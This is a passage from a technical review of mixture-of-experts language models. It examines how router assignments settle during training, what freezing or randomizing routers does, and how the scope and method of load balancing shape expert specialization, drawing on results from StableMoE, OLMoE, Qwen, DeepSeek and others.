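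Such near ties might help explain why the first layer settles slowly. *LibMoE* also reports almost no gap between the top two scores in the first layer of most of its small language models. But ties that flip back and forth should raise the change rate as well as lower saturation, and Nguyen and colleagues found only a modestly different change rate in that layer, so near ties are at most part of the explanation.

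Jha and colleagues' method records the expert with the highest router score. This is safe in their models, which have no balancing offsets, but in Kimi-K3, a very large open model that uses them, it would often record an expert that never processes the token. Jin and colleagues found that in some Kimi-K3 layers, the offsets override the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens. The offsets also occasionally promote experts that the router ranks below 400th.

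## Routing fluctuation and experiments that freeze the router

Researchers can also force routing to settle and see whether the model gets better or worse. The best-known attempt is StableMoE, which Dai and colleagues built in 2022 because they considered late changes in routing a training flaw.

### Fluctuation in BASE Layer

The evidence came from a 60,000-step training run of BASE Layer, which sends each token to one expert. The expert for each token in a validation set was recorded every 500 steps. Of these tokens, 40.9% changed experts at least once after the first 20% of training, 29.1% after the halfway point, and 15.4% after the 80% point.

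Dai and colleagues argued that these changes waste data. If a token goes to expert 5 for the first half of training and to expert 9 from then on, the finished model runs only expert 9 on that token and doesn't use what expert 5 learned from it. The argument is plausible, but they probably overstate the loss. Expert 5 can still apply what it learned to similar tokens that it continues to receive, and the attention layers learned from the token throughout training. The token may also have moved because expert 9 handles it better.

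These percentages are mostly consistent with the reports of early settling. They imply that top-1 saturation, the share of tokens already assigned to their final expert, was at least 59.1% after 20% of training, at least 70.9% after half, and at least 84.6% after 80%. In the largest FLAME-MoE model, most layers had passed 70% saturation by the midpoint of training. That model trained on 23 billion tokens, compared with roughly 31 billion for BASE Layer. The comparison is loose because the two models choose different numbers of experts per token, but BASE Layer's routing does not look unusually unsettled.

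The measure is also very strict. Even if 99.3% of tokens kept their expert from one check to the next, 15.4% would be unsettled at the 80% mark, assuming every token were equally likely to move. *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) uses "routing fluctuation" for a much more lenient measure, the share of tokens that switch experts between the last two epochs, so figures with that name are not always comparable. *Grouter* is strict in another way, because it counts a token as stable only if all of its experts stay the same. If each of eight experts had an independent 95% chance of staying, only 66% of tokens would count as stable.

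BASE Layer's design may have added some real movement. During training it assigns tokens by auction, which gives every expert an equal share of the batch and maximizes the total score. A token can therefore lose its expert to another token even if its own scores haven't changed. If Dai and colleagues also used the auction on the validation text, this would have raised their figures directly. The effect of the number of experts is less clear. Jha and colleagues found slightly lower stability with more experts, and also with fewer, larger experts per token. BASE Layer had only 32 experts, which should make routing more stable, but it used one large expert per token, which should make it less stable. It also had a single mixture-of-experts layer, in the middle of the network, so its figures can't show differences between layers.

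### Learning a routing rule, then freezing it

StableMoE trains in two stages. For the first 6,000 steps, the model learns its routing in the usual way, with one expert per token and a balancing loss. Meanwhile, a much smaller router learns to predict which expert each token goes to. It ignores the hidden state and looks only at the token's vocabulary entry $v$, for which it learns an embedding $D(v)$ of 50 numbers. It also learns a vector $\hat{r}_i$ for each expert, and it chooses

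$$\hat{e}(v) = \arg\max_i\; \hat{r}_i \cdot D(v)$$

For the remaining 54,000 steps, this small router stays fixed and chooses the expert for every token. The original expert scores keep training, but now they only set the gate weight on the chosen expert's output. The balancing loss is no longer needed.

The small router's only input is the vocabulary entry, so it sends "bank" to the same expert in every sentence. StableMoE therefore routes with a lookup table for 90% of training. The table groups words sensibly, with one expert receiving mostly pronouns, another mostly conjunctions and another mostly adjectives.

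Dai and colleagues compared it with three other designs at two sizes. Hash Layer also uses a fixed table that assigns vocabulary entries to experts, but the table is not learned.

| Model | How it chooses the expert | Test perplexity, base model | Test perplexity, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | Highest score | 19.20 | 16.21 |
| BASE Layer | Auction | 19.69 | 15.75 |
| Hash Layer | Fixed table, not learned | 19.25 | 15.79 |
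| StableMoE | Learned table, frozen after 10% of training | 18.93 | 15.59 |

StableMoE did best at both sizes. However, BASE Layer came last at the base size and second at the large size, so fluctuation is probably not the main reason these models perform differently.

The ablations isolate the effect of freezing better. When StableMoE stayed in its first stage for the whole run, its validation perplexity was 19.48, compared with 19.28 for the full method, so freezing improved perplexity by about 1%. Freezing later helped less, with a perplexity of 19.34 when the router was frozen after 25% of training and 19.41 after 50%. We'd expect this pattern if fluctuation slightly harms training for as long as it lasts.

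Adding the same freeze to BASE Layer had a larger effect, lowering perplexity from 20.04 to 19.41. But the freeze also replaced BASE Layer's auction, which sometimes sends tokens to poorly suited experts, so some of the gain may have come from that.

The word-embedding router did surprisingly well for one that ignores context. Dai and colleagues also tried small routers that see neighboring words, using a convolutional network or one to three transformer layers. With a first stage of 15,000 steps, these reached perplexities between 19.38 and 19.65, no better than the word-embedding router's 19.34. They argue that a choice among 32 experts gives a complex router too little information to learn from. *Grouter* adds that the small router has to imitate a target that is still changing.

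### Routers that never train

A more drastic test keeps the router at its random starting weights for the whole run. In *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) compared this frozen router with a learned one and with one that got new random weights at every step. Their models were based on GPT-2 small, with four experts per layer and two used per token, and were trained on about 6 billion tokens. Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) ran a similar comparison with eight experts in *Self-Routing*. Their random router ignored the token and drew new scores each time.

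| Perplexity | Learned router | Frozen random router | New random routing every step | Dense model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, multilingual Wikipedia | 9.91 | 9.81 | 11.75 | 10.83 |
| Fan and colleagues, English web text | 22.63 | 22.69 | 26.88 | 24.39 |
| Mohamud and colleagues, WikiText | 26.7 | 27.0 | 34.6 | 33.6 |

The frozen routers nearly matched the learned ones, but routing that changed at every step removed the whole benefit of having experts. It did worse than a dense model with the same number of active parameters in Fan and colleagues' tests, and worse than a dense model that does half the feed-forward computation in Mohamud and colleagues' test.

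Fan and colleagues' version of random routing is more informative. Their router still used the hidden state, so similar tokens in a batch still tended to go to the same expert, but at the next step tokens of that kind went to a different expert. Grouping similar tokens is evidently not enough if no expert repeatedly receives the same kind of token.

### How a model adapts to a fixed router

A frozen random router can work because the hidden states can change to suit it. When a learned router improves, training moves the row $r_i$ of a helpful expert toward the hidden state $x$. The same scores also send a gradient back to the hidden state:

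$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right|_{\text{through the gate}} = \sum_i p_i\,\big(g\cdot E_i(x) - g\cdot y\big)\; r_i$$

$g$ is again the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $y$. If expert $i$ lowers the loss by more than the layer's whole output does, training changes the embeddings and the lower layers so that $x$ moves toward $r_i$. This also happens in ordinary training, but when the router is frozen, a token's scores can change only through $x$.

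In the toy layer from the first section, the hidden state (2, 1) gives expert 2 a score of 2 and expert 4 a score of 1. If the lower layers learn to produce (1.2, 1.8) for this token instead, the scores become 1.2 and 1.8, and expert 4 ranks first even though no router weight has changed.

Freezing the router's weights does not fix the assignment of tokens to experts. The results in the table show that a model can work without training its router weights, but not that tokens kept the same experts. StableMoE's second stage and Hash Layer do fix the assignments, because they choose experts without using the hidden state.

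Mohamud and colleagues went further and removed the router. In their method, a few coordinates of the hidden state serve directly as the expert scores. With three random seeds each, validation loss averaged 2.712 for this method and 2.711 for a learned router. In a model with 2.01 billion total parameters, the losses were 2.785 and 2.782.

Plots of the hidden states show that tokens for different experts separate more clearly in the routing coordinates than in others. Some of this separation is automatic, since a token's expert is by definition the one with the largest routing coordinate. Experts also came to receive recognizable kinds of token, such as punctuation, numbers and function words. This is better evidence that the rest of the model adapted to the routing, because an arbitrary choice of coordinates could not produce these groupings on its own.

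Most of these comparisons ran without a load-balancing loss, which may have favored the simpler, router-free version. In a 692-million-parameter model, adding this loss improved the learned router from 2.842 to 2.821 but the router-free version only from 2.838 to 2.833, which gave the learned router a small but visible advantage.

Do, Le and colleagues (2023) argue in *HyperRouter* that a fixed router restricts what the hidden states can learn. The gradient above is always a linear combination of the router's rows, so with $N$ experts and a fixed router, it stays in the span of the same $N$ rows for the whole run. A learned router has the same limit at any single step, but its rows change during training. The restriction applies only to the gradient through the gate, and the hidden state also gets a gradient through the experts. It is hard to tell from the formula how much the limit matters.

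Their experiments give the objection some support. They tested SMoE-Dropout, an earlier method that combines a fixed random router with a gradual increase in the number of experts per token. It did better than a trained router in their small models. In their largest model, which trained for 100,000 steps instead of 400,000, the trained router did better at every number of experts they tried. With two experts, the trained router needed 1.216 bits to predict each character, compared with 1.298 for SMoE-Dropout. A fixed router may therefore need longer training in a bigger model, though the changing number of experts makes this comparison hard to interpret.

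### Different routing designs with equal quality

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, argue that "routing topology", the way a token moves through the experts within a layer, does not determine how well a model predicts text. For example, one design selects 12 experts at once, while another selects 4 at a time in three rounds and updates the hidden state after each round.

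Five routing designs were trained with three seeds each, using 1,024 tiny experts per layer, about 80 million parameters and 1.64 billion tokens of text. The 15 runs ended with perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72, and a statistical test found the designs equivalent to within about one point. One reason is that the repeated selections mostly push the hidden state in the same direction. A single selection with a larger output scale did just as well.

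This is good evidence about those five designs, but all five learned their routing and scored experts by the angle between the token and a learned vector for each expert. Quality varied more outside that group. In single runs, an ordinary linear router reached 32.76, frozen random expert vectors 35.03, and a fixed assignment based on a token's position 36.04. Repeated runs of the same design had a standard deviation of at most 0.25, so these differences are probably real. Much of the linear router's advantage came from having more routing parameters, since the angle-based router reached 33.14 when given a similar number.

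A dense model with the same computation per token reached 34.49. Both fixed schemes were worse, so their experts brought no benefit, and the five learned designs were only about as good as the dense model. Since the learned designs gain so little from routing, their equal quality is less surprising. The linear router's gain of 1.7 points over the dense model disappears when routing is fixed, although Ternovtsii and Bilak describe the fixed schemes as degrading gracefully.

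The gap between a frozen random router and a learned one also seems to grow with the number of experts. It was about zero with 4 experts and 1% with 8. With 1,024, the frozen router was 3% worse than the best run of the five learned designs and 7% worse than the linear router. Three small studies with different architectures can't establish a trend, but one is plausible. If a layer has fewer experts than the hidden state has dimensions, and the router rows point in independent directions, then for every possible combination of scores there is a hidden state that produces it. Ternovtsii and Bilak's router compared 1,024 experts in a space of only 64 dimensions, where most combinations are impossible, and training can change which ones are impossible only if the router is learned.

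### Consistency against content

These experiments bear on whether consistent routing matters more than which tokens share an expert. Dai and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. Freezing StableMoE's routing lowered validation perplexity by 0.20. Hash Layer's routing is just as consistent, but its token groups are not learned, and its perplexity was 0.35 higher than StableMoE's. Part of that difference may come from the gate, because Hash Layer does not weight its experts' outputs. Even so, the evidence doesn't favor consistency over how tokens are grouped.

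Experts are useless when routing changes completely at every step, but ordinary training already provides most of the consistency they need. Eliminating the remaining changes improved results by about 1% in StableMoE. Routing that settles early therefore probably helps experts, but a minority of tokens changing experts late in training does little damage.

Consistent routing also matters more as training proceeds. *Grouter* randomized the router's output at different points in a run. Training tolerated this after 1,000 steps, but randomizing the output later caused instability and spikes in the loss. This fits the suggestion that sending a token to an unfamiliar expert becomes harmful once experts have specialized. It doesn't show that this harm makes routing settle, because the test randomized routing for all tokens at once and did not compare when the harm appears with when routing settles.

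### Fixed routing in recent models

The largest reported gain from fixed routing comes from *Grouter*, which trained a separate 60-million-parameter network to imitate the first router of the finished model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The frozen network then routed tokens in every layer of new models, from the first step of pretraining. A 550-million-parameter model matched the baseline's final loss with 23.3% of the data. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens reached a loss of 1.76 instead of 2.74, or a perplexity of about 5.8 instead of 15.5.

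That is a much larger improvement than StableMoE's 1%, but it calls for caution because the frozen network reads the whole passage, including later tokens. Its choice of experts could therefore leak information about the words the model is supposed to predict. The leak may be small, because the frozen network imitates the Qwen router, which cannot see later tokens, and a version without access to them was only slightly worse after 10 billion tokens (3.342 against 3.318). But the advantage kept widening with further training, so a full-length run with the restricted version is needed.

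Another experiment in the paper suggests that freezing is not the source of the gain. When the frozen network imitated a 550-million-parameter model trained on only 30 billion tokens, the new model did about as well as the baseline. Routing was fixed from the first step here too, so the benefit must have come from something specific to the Qwen version, perhaps better groupings of tokens.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model that also uses fixed assignments, but only in its first layers, where experts chosen by a hash of the token's vocabulary entry replace the ordinary feed-forward networks. According to the model's documentation, this applies to the first three layers by default, and a learned gate still weights the chosen experts, as in StableMoE's second stage. Fixing assignments in the early layers makes sense given how slowly the first layer settles in OLMoE. The model shows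 that a fixed table is workable at this scale, but not how it compares with learned routing in the same layers.

When the loss spiked during DeepSeek-V4's training, the system also temporarily used slightly older weights to choose experts and current weights for everything else, according to *DeepSeek V4*, an online guide to the model. This delays changes in routing without stopping them, and DeepSeek has no settled theory of why it helps. Other developers freeze the router only after pretraining. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), for example, reports freezing it for reinforcement learning.

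StableMoE's schedule, in which a model learns its routing and then freezes it partway through pretraining, seems not to have been tested in a large modern model. *Grouter* includes it as a baseline, but in a small model trained on 30 billion tokens. The early studies used one or two experts per token, and their longest run was far shorter than OLMoE's. Adapting to a frozen router may also be harder for a large model. In GPT-2 small, 12 routers with 8 experts each could together read at most 96 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions. OLMoE's 16 routers, with 64 experts each, could read up to 1,024 of 2,048.

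OLMoE's checkpoints and data are public, so researchers could resume training from step 5,000 in three versions: one unchanged, one with the router weights frozen, and one with the assignments fixed by a small router that takes only earlier tokens as input. In the second version, any changes in assignment would have to come from the hidden states. If the third version ended with the same loss as the first, the roughly 40% of assignments that still change after step 5,000 in OLMoE's most settled layers would be of little use to the model.

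## How load balancing affects the specialization that forms

If most routing forms early, the pressures on the router during that period may determine what the experts specialize in. Load balancing is one of the strongest of these pressures. Every balancing rule pushes the router to use the experts evenly, but even use within one passage is a much stricter requirement than even use across a whole batch. This difference in scope seems to affect specialization more than whether the balancing is done with a loss or with offsets.

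### Even use within a passage or across a batch

Large training runs split each batch across many processors. Many training frameworks compute the load-balancing loss separately on each processor and then average the results. A processor often holds only a few passages at a time, called a micro-batch, so the loss penalizes uneven use of experts within those few passages.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses one per token. One processor holds a passage of code and another holds a passage of prose. The router sends half the code tokens to expert 1 and half to expert 2, and splits the prose tokens evenly between experts 3 and 4, always with a probability near 1. On the first processor, the token shares $f$ and average probabilities $P$ are both (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), so the load-balancing loss is $4 \times (1/4 + 1/4) = 2$. The loss on the second processor is also 2. If the router spread each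 passage evenly over all four experts, both losses would be 1. Training therefore pushes the router to make every expert handle both code and prose.

Over the two passages together, each expert receives a quarter of the tokens in either arrangement, so the balancing loss is 1 for both. Batch-wide balancing therefore neither penalizes nor rewards separate experts for code and prose, and any reason to separate the domains has to come from the prediction loss. Balancing can still conflict with this separation when one domain is larger. If three quarters of the text were code, experts 1 and 2 would each receive 3/8 of the tokens and the balancing loss would be 1.25. The router could restore balance by giving code three experts and prose one.

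*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared the two scopes in language models. In the batch-wide version, the processors share only the token counts for each expert, and each processor combines these with its own average probabilities. When a batch is too large to process at once, a running total of the counts approximates the full batch.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Passages balanced together | Perplexity |
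|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 |
| | | 512 | 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 | 7.347 |
| | | 512 | 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 |
| | | 512 | 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 |
| | | 128, with running total | 5.779 |

The wider scope gave lower perplexity every time, and widening it to 128 passages gave most of the benefit. Weakening the narrow-scope loss instead helped less. The best of the three coefficients tried lowered the first model's perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154.

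Nearly all of the gain from a wider scope comes from the greater variety of its text. A wider scope also includes more tokens, which could also help by making the counts less noisy. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole batch, but only as many as a micro-batch contains. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full batch.

Expert selection also differed more between domains with batch-wide balancing. With narrow balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on the plotted code, math or literature data. With batch-wide balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on math. Related domains, such as Chinese law and Chinese literature, also shared many of their most-used experts under batch-wide balancing.

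Qiu and colleagues suggest that narrow balancing partly explains why earlier models, including OpenMoE, spread domains so evenly. This is plausible, but OLMoE shows that domain specialization can still form under narrow balancing. Ai2 reports that it also balanced OLMoE within micro-batches, yet one expert receives nearly every token of scientific text from arXiv. The balancing loss is a penalty with a small coefficient, so a large enough gain in prediction can outweigh it.

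### Changing the scope partway through training

If routing settles early, widening the scope of balancing late should help less. Qiu and colleagues tested this with the 3.4-billion-parameter model over 100,000 steps. Balancing over two passages throughout gave a perplexity of 7.383, and balancing over 512 throughout gave 7.199. Switching from two to 512 after 10% of training gave 7.283, about 54% of the full gain. Switching after 30% of training gave 47% of the gain, and switching after 50% gave 33%.

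They conclude that the router had already saturated before the switch. The 10% result is the most striking because almost half of the benefit was lost even though 90% of training remained. But perplexity alone can't show whether the router kept its old assignments. The experts might have learned overlapping functions by then, which would slow the gain even if many tokens moved. Measuring router saturation across the switch would distinguish these explanations.

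In the reverse switch, a model that balanced over 512 passages for the first half of training and over 2 for the second ended at 7.373, losing about 95% of the advantage. If its early routing had been rigid, much of the advantage should have survived. The narrow loss apparently forced tokens away from experts that suited them. Settled routing may therefore be better described as routing that persists unless something pushes hard against it. Relaxing a constraint permits a better arrangement but doesn't push the router toward it, whereas tightening a constraint penalizes the existing arrangement. The bilingual model that changed its routing when German entered the data also fits this description.

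### A test with a known good router

Nobody knows the best routing for ordinary text, so it is hard to say how specialized experts should be. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing data for which a good routing is fairly obvious. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages (German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic). The models have 32 experts and use four per token, so each language can have four experts of its own.

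Falke and colleagues' reference router enforces this division for only some tokens. Digits, punctuation and names appear in every language, and forcing them into language groups made the model worse than letting the router learn all the routing. The researchers trained a classifier to predict each token's language. The half of the tokens with the most confident correct predictions had to use their language's experts, and the rest could go to any expert. This gave a lower validation loss than any learned router they tried.

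To compare learned routers with this reference, they measured how far each expert's language-specific tokens come from a single language (routing purity) and how evenly the model uses its experts:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_d\, q_i(d), \qquad \text{utilization} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\!\left(f_i, \tfrac{1}{N}\right)$$

Here $q_i(d)$ is the share of expert $i$'s tokens that come from language $d$. An expert whose tokens are spread evenly across the eight languages contributes 1/8 to the purity average, and one whose tokens all come from a single language contributes 1. If half the experts split all the tokens evenly, utilization is 0.5.

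Across 98 configurations, the number of passages balanced together mattered most. When the balancing loss covered only one passage, weakening it raised purity but lowered utilization. Models balanced over more passages could have more of both, and they also had lower validation loss. Four balancing methods, including the balancing loss, the offsets and the auction from BASE Layer, all did well once they covered enough passages.

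Purity and utilization both stabilized after 25 to 30% of training, or about 3 billion tokens. This agrees with the early settling in other small runs, although a layer's purity can stay constant while individual tokens move between experts that serve the same language.

Languages in different scripts are unusually easy to tell apart, since a single token often identifies the language. The test models also had only one layer. Falke and colleagues therefore trained larger models, with 9.6 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary training data. Wider scope again lowered the loss, with utilization at about 0.96 in every run. The improvement was larger on scientific papers and mathematics than on general web text, as one would expect if the experts had specialized more by domain. The evidence for these larger models comes from the loss, because measuring purity requires a reference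 router.

Batch-wide balancing loses its benefit under a common design choice, which is to limit how many tokens each expert can take from a processor's share of the batch. A passage of code can then overload the code experts, and the excess tokens skip the layer. Under strict limits, strong balancing within single passages gave the lowest loss because it avoided dropping tokens. Even without dropping, specialized experts create uneven work. In the Qwen team's largest model, batch-wide balancing slowed each step by 5.8%, and adding a very weak micro-batch balancing loss cut the slowdown to 2.6% with little harm to perplexity.

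### Loss or offsets

The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" (2024) compared two models with 16 billion parameters on text from different domains. One used a balancing loss and the other used offsets. The experts in the model with offsets specialized more clearly by domain.

This comparison can't show whether the difference arose because the offsets send no gradient to the router, since the scope of balancing also changed. The loss applied within each sequence, while the offsets responded to counts from the whole batch. The report also includes results for a loss computed over the whole batch, which, as Qiu and colleagues point out, performed about as well as the offsets.

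The Qwen team's own runs better separate the effect of the balancing method from the effect of its scope, the number of passages counted. With counts from only four passages, perplexity was 8.521 for the offsets, worse than 8.167 for the loss. With counts from 512 passages, it was 8.080 for the offsets and 8.038 for the loss. The offset models also used a sigmoid gate, so these small differences between methods don't mean much. But widening the scope lowered the offset models' perplexity by 0.441, far more than the 0.042 difference between methods at the wide scope.

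### Whether the balancing loss makes router rows alike

Ahrac and colleagues make a more direct argument against the balancing loss. They argue that it pulls the router's rows together because it updates every row on every token. They trained two models with about 1 billion parameters from the same starting weights, one with offsets and one with the balancing loss. They then measured the cosine similarity between pairs of router rows, which is 1 for rows pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular rows.

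| Average cosine similarity | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss and z-loss | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Offsets | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The difference is large, but the table's first row shows a complication: the model with the balancing loss also had the router z-loss. The z-loss may well be the main cause. For one token, the gradients of the two losses on the score $z_k$ are proportional to

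$$p_k\Big(f_k - \sum_i p_i f_i\Big) \quad\text{(balancing loss)}, \qquad p_k \log \sum_j e^{z_j} \quad\text{(z-loss)}$$

The balancing gradients sum to exactly zero across all experts, so under plain gradient descent this loss can't change the average row. But the average row has to be large for the rows to be this similar. With 64 rows of equal length, an average similarity of 0.63 requires an average row about 80% as long as each individual row.

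The z-loss gradients, by contrast, all have the same sign, so they push every row in the same direction. If all 64 scores are equal, the z-loss reaches zero only when each score is $-\ln 64$, or about −4.16. The rows can produce such scores by sharing a component that points away from the average hidden state. AdamW rescales the gradients, so the balancing-loss gradients cancel only approximately. The rows in layer 0 also became somewhat alike with neither loss, so something else contributes. Training a third model with the balancing loss but no z-loss would show how much each loss matters.

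It is also unclear how much the similarity hurts. The two models' training perplexities differed by less than 1%. A component shared by all rows adds the same amount to every expert's score, so it can't change which experts rank highest or, with a softmax gate, their weights. The similarity would be harmful if the differences between the rows had also shrunk, but the average cosine doesn't show whether they did. Comparing the rows after subtracting their average would be more informative.

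Li, Jin and colleagues found that in sparse models with about 50 billion parameters, a large z-loss coefficient drives expert collapse in the last layer, where a few experts come to dominate. They add that people often mistake the z-loss for a balancing tool. It isn't one, because it can fall to zero without any change in routing. In the toy layer from the first section, subtracting 2.44 from all four scores would do this. Their claim about collapse concerns large coefficients, so it need not conflict with OLMoE's better results at 0.001.

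The same z-loss reportedly also helped the early layers, where the problem was that experts hardly differed. With the AdamW optimizer, this problem tended to appear in early layers, while a few experts tended to dominate in later layers. A single rule applied equally at every depth may therefore suit some layers badly.

Experts can also process equal numbers of tokens while one of them receives most of the gate weight. Suppose two experts each process 100 tokens, with average gate weights of 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The first then supplies 90 units of weight, 80% more than an even share of 50. Li, Jin and colleagues propose measuring this weighted load alongside token counts.

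### When the whole batch comes from one domain

Batch-wide balancing helps only if the batch is varied. If both passages in the two-domain example were code, balancing would again require code to use all four experts. Hou and Yurtsever tested something close to this by training the released OLMoE model for another 16,500 steps, either on a mixture of six domains or on code alone, with different balancing rules. They then measured the mutual information between a passage's domain and the experts chosen for it, which was 0.141 in the starting model.

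| Balancing during continued training | After mixed text | After code alone | After code alone, offsets removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.146 | 0.137 | – |
| Balancing loss | 0.135 | 0.110 | – |
| Offsets, fixed step | 0.145 | 0.074 | 0.110 |
| Offsets, step proportional to imbalance | 0.145 | 0.074 | 0.111 |

On mixed text, offsets evened out the load with almost no drop in specialization, while the balancing loss reduced specialization slightly. On code alone, the offsets reduced specialization more than the loss did, nearly halving the score. They also balanced the load on code much better, which accounts for at least part of this reversal. The busiest expert carried 46% more than an even share with fixed-step offsets and 429% more with the loss. When Hou and Yurtsever raised the loss coefficient to 0.4, the load was still less even than with offsets, and the model kept less domain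 information than the offset models did.

Removing the offsets from the finished models restored more than half of the lost information, which means that much of the loss came from the selection step rather than the router's weights. Removing them also lowered perplexity by 0.9% on code and 2.6% on the earlier mixture. At least in these models, balancing was sending some tokens to experts that predicted them less well.

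These scores come from one training run per rule. Resampling the test passages changes them by only a few thousandths, but that doesn't measure how much they would vary between training runs. The gap between 0.110 and 0.074 looks too large to be explained by that variation, but the gap between 0.135 and 0.145 is less certain.

### Training experts to differ

Wide balancing allows domain specialization without asking for it. Some developers add an explicit incentive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, use domain labels on the training text. For each domain $d$ in a batch, they average the router's probabilities into one distribution $\bar{p}_d$, and then penalize pairs of domains whose distributions are too similar:

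$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ED}} = \text{average over pairs } (d, d') \text{ of } -\log\big(D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\bar{p}_d, \bar{p}_{d'}) + \epsilon\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2$ for distributions that don't overlap. The constant $\epsilon$, for example $10^{-8}$, keeps the logarithm finite. In the two-domain example, this loss is about 0.37 when code and prose use separate experts and 18.4 when both use all four equally. The balancing loss still applies, so the two losses together favor experts that differ by domain but share the total load.

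The models had 3, 8 and 15 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text. With 49 topic labels, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 34.13 to 34.91 for the 3-billion model, from 35.10 to 35.77 for the 8-billion model and from 35.59 to 36.65 for the 15-billion model. With three labels, one for each source, the two larger models improved, but the smallest fell to 33.98.

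I would not read much into the claim that the benefit grows with model size, since the middle model gained least.

The gains are also fragile. About half of the largest model's improvement comes from one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, whose score rose from 29.83 to 33.56. Both scores are consistent with a 295-question test, on which the difference would be 11 questions.

The evidence that the experts became more distinct is better. Li, Chen and colleagues shuffled the rows of the router in one layer at a time, so that tokens went to the wrong experts, and measured how much perplexity rose. For most layers, perplexity rose more in the models with the divergence loss, and for layer 4 it rose far more in the model with 49 labels.

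*EMO*, from Ai2, needs no labels because it relies on a document usually staying within one domain. For each training document, the model averages the router's probabilities over all tokens and takes the $d$ experts with the highest averages as the document's pool. The router then selects each token's experts from that pool. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the finished model works with subsets of experts of many sizes.

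Restricting each document's tokens to a small pool of experts would conflict with load balancing inside a micro-batch, which pushes those tokens toward all the experts. Ai2 found that training was unstable with micro-batch balancing and stable when the processors combined their counts of tokens per expert. Different documents can then use different experts while the overall load stays even.

Ai2 tested the result by deleting most of the experts without further training. For each subject area, it kept only the experts that the router favored on a small set of examples.

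| Experts kept per layer | 128 (all) | 32 | 16 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, MMLU | 42.4 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 22.7 |
| EMO, MMLU | 42.8 | 41.4 | 39.9 | 36.1 |
| Standard model, GSM8K | 13.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| EMO, GSM8K | 12.0 | 11.7 | 12.2 | 6.9 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, on which guessing scores about 25, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems. When each model kept only a quarter of its experts, EMO lost 1.4 points on MMLU and the standard model lost 11.6. This is much stronger evidence of specialization than routing frequencies, because the remaining experts had to answer without the others. EMO's full model may be slightly worse than the standard one. Ai2 describes the two as matching, but EMO scored lower on four of the five benchmark groups, by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

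The two models also divide text differently. When Ai2 grouped tokens by their routing, the standard model's groups included prepositions, possessives and forms of "to be", while EMO's included health, U.S. politics and film reviews. The standard model apparently used batch-wide balancing too, since Ai2 lists micro-batch balancing among the outdated features of OLMoE. Batch-wide balancing evidently doesn't guarantee that a router will divide text mainly by domain.

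Ai2 also tried introducing document pools only in the final annealing phase of a standard model. Some of the same structure appeared, but training with pools from the start worked best. This is consistent with routing settling early in training, but annealing is short and uses a low learning rate, so the effect would probably be limited even if routing had not settled early.

### Whether balancing leaves the best experts underused

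Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ban&Pick* that load balancing and early settling together leave some valuable experts underused. While routing forms, the balancing loss limits how often the router can choose any expert. Routing then settles, but the experts keep improving. Some become unusually valuable, yet the router keeps choosing them only as often as it did before they matured.

As evidence that routing settles early, the paper cites 60% saturation at a very early checkpoint and 80% after 40% of pretraining. It attributes the 80% figure to OpenMoE, but both figures come from OLMoE and describe only that model's most saturated layers.

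The experiments use fully trained models. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, adding one particular expert in layer 1 for every token raised accuracy on Winogrande, a commonsense test, by 1.81 points. Adding three such experts raised it from 71.67% to 74.39%. But the search tested the three most-used experts in every layer and chose among them by their Winogrande scores, so some of the gain is probably luck.

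In a second experiment, the researchers chose the experts more carefully. They removed frequently used experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions on math questions changed. Most removals had little effect, but a few had a large one. Forcing the router to include the most influential expert fixed 5 of 24 problems the model had got wrong, while forcing it to include experts with little influence fixed few or none. The full method, which also drops experts that contribute little, raised the score on the AIME 2024 math competition from 80.67 to 84.66.

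So some experts probably are underused on some tasks, but the explanation is much less certain. Balancing limits an expert's total use throughout training, and would do so even if routing never settled, so early settling may not be needed to explain the underuse. The limit also doesn't apply to each domain separately when the balancing scope is wide. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per token, so an even share is 6.25%. A domain that supplies 6.25% of the text could send every token to the same expert without overloading it. One expert in this model processes 66.9% of code tokens.

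Both models had also been through post-training, which could have changed which experts matter without changing the router to match. Forcing the important experts in regardless of their scores lowered accuracy on two of three math tests when they replaced other experts. The best results came from including them only when they already ranked among the top 16. These results fit a router that narrowly misses good choices better than one that uses its best experts far less than it should.

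OLMoE's checkpoints would allow a direct test of this argument. If it is right, the most influential experts should become more important after the first checkpoint while the router's use of them hardly changes. If they were already the most influential at step 5,000, or if their use rose along with their importance, the argument would be wrong for OLMoE.

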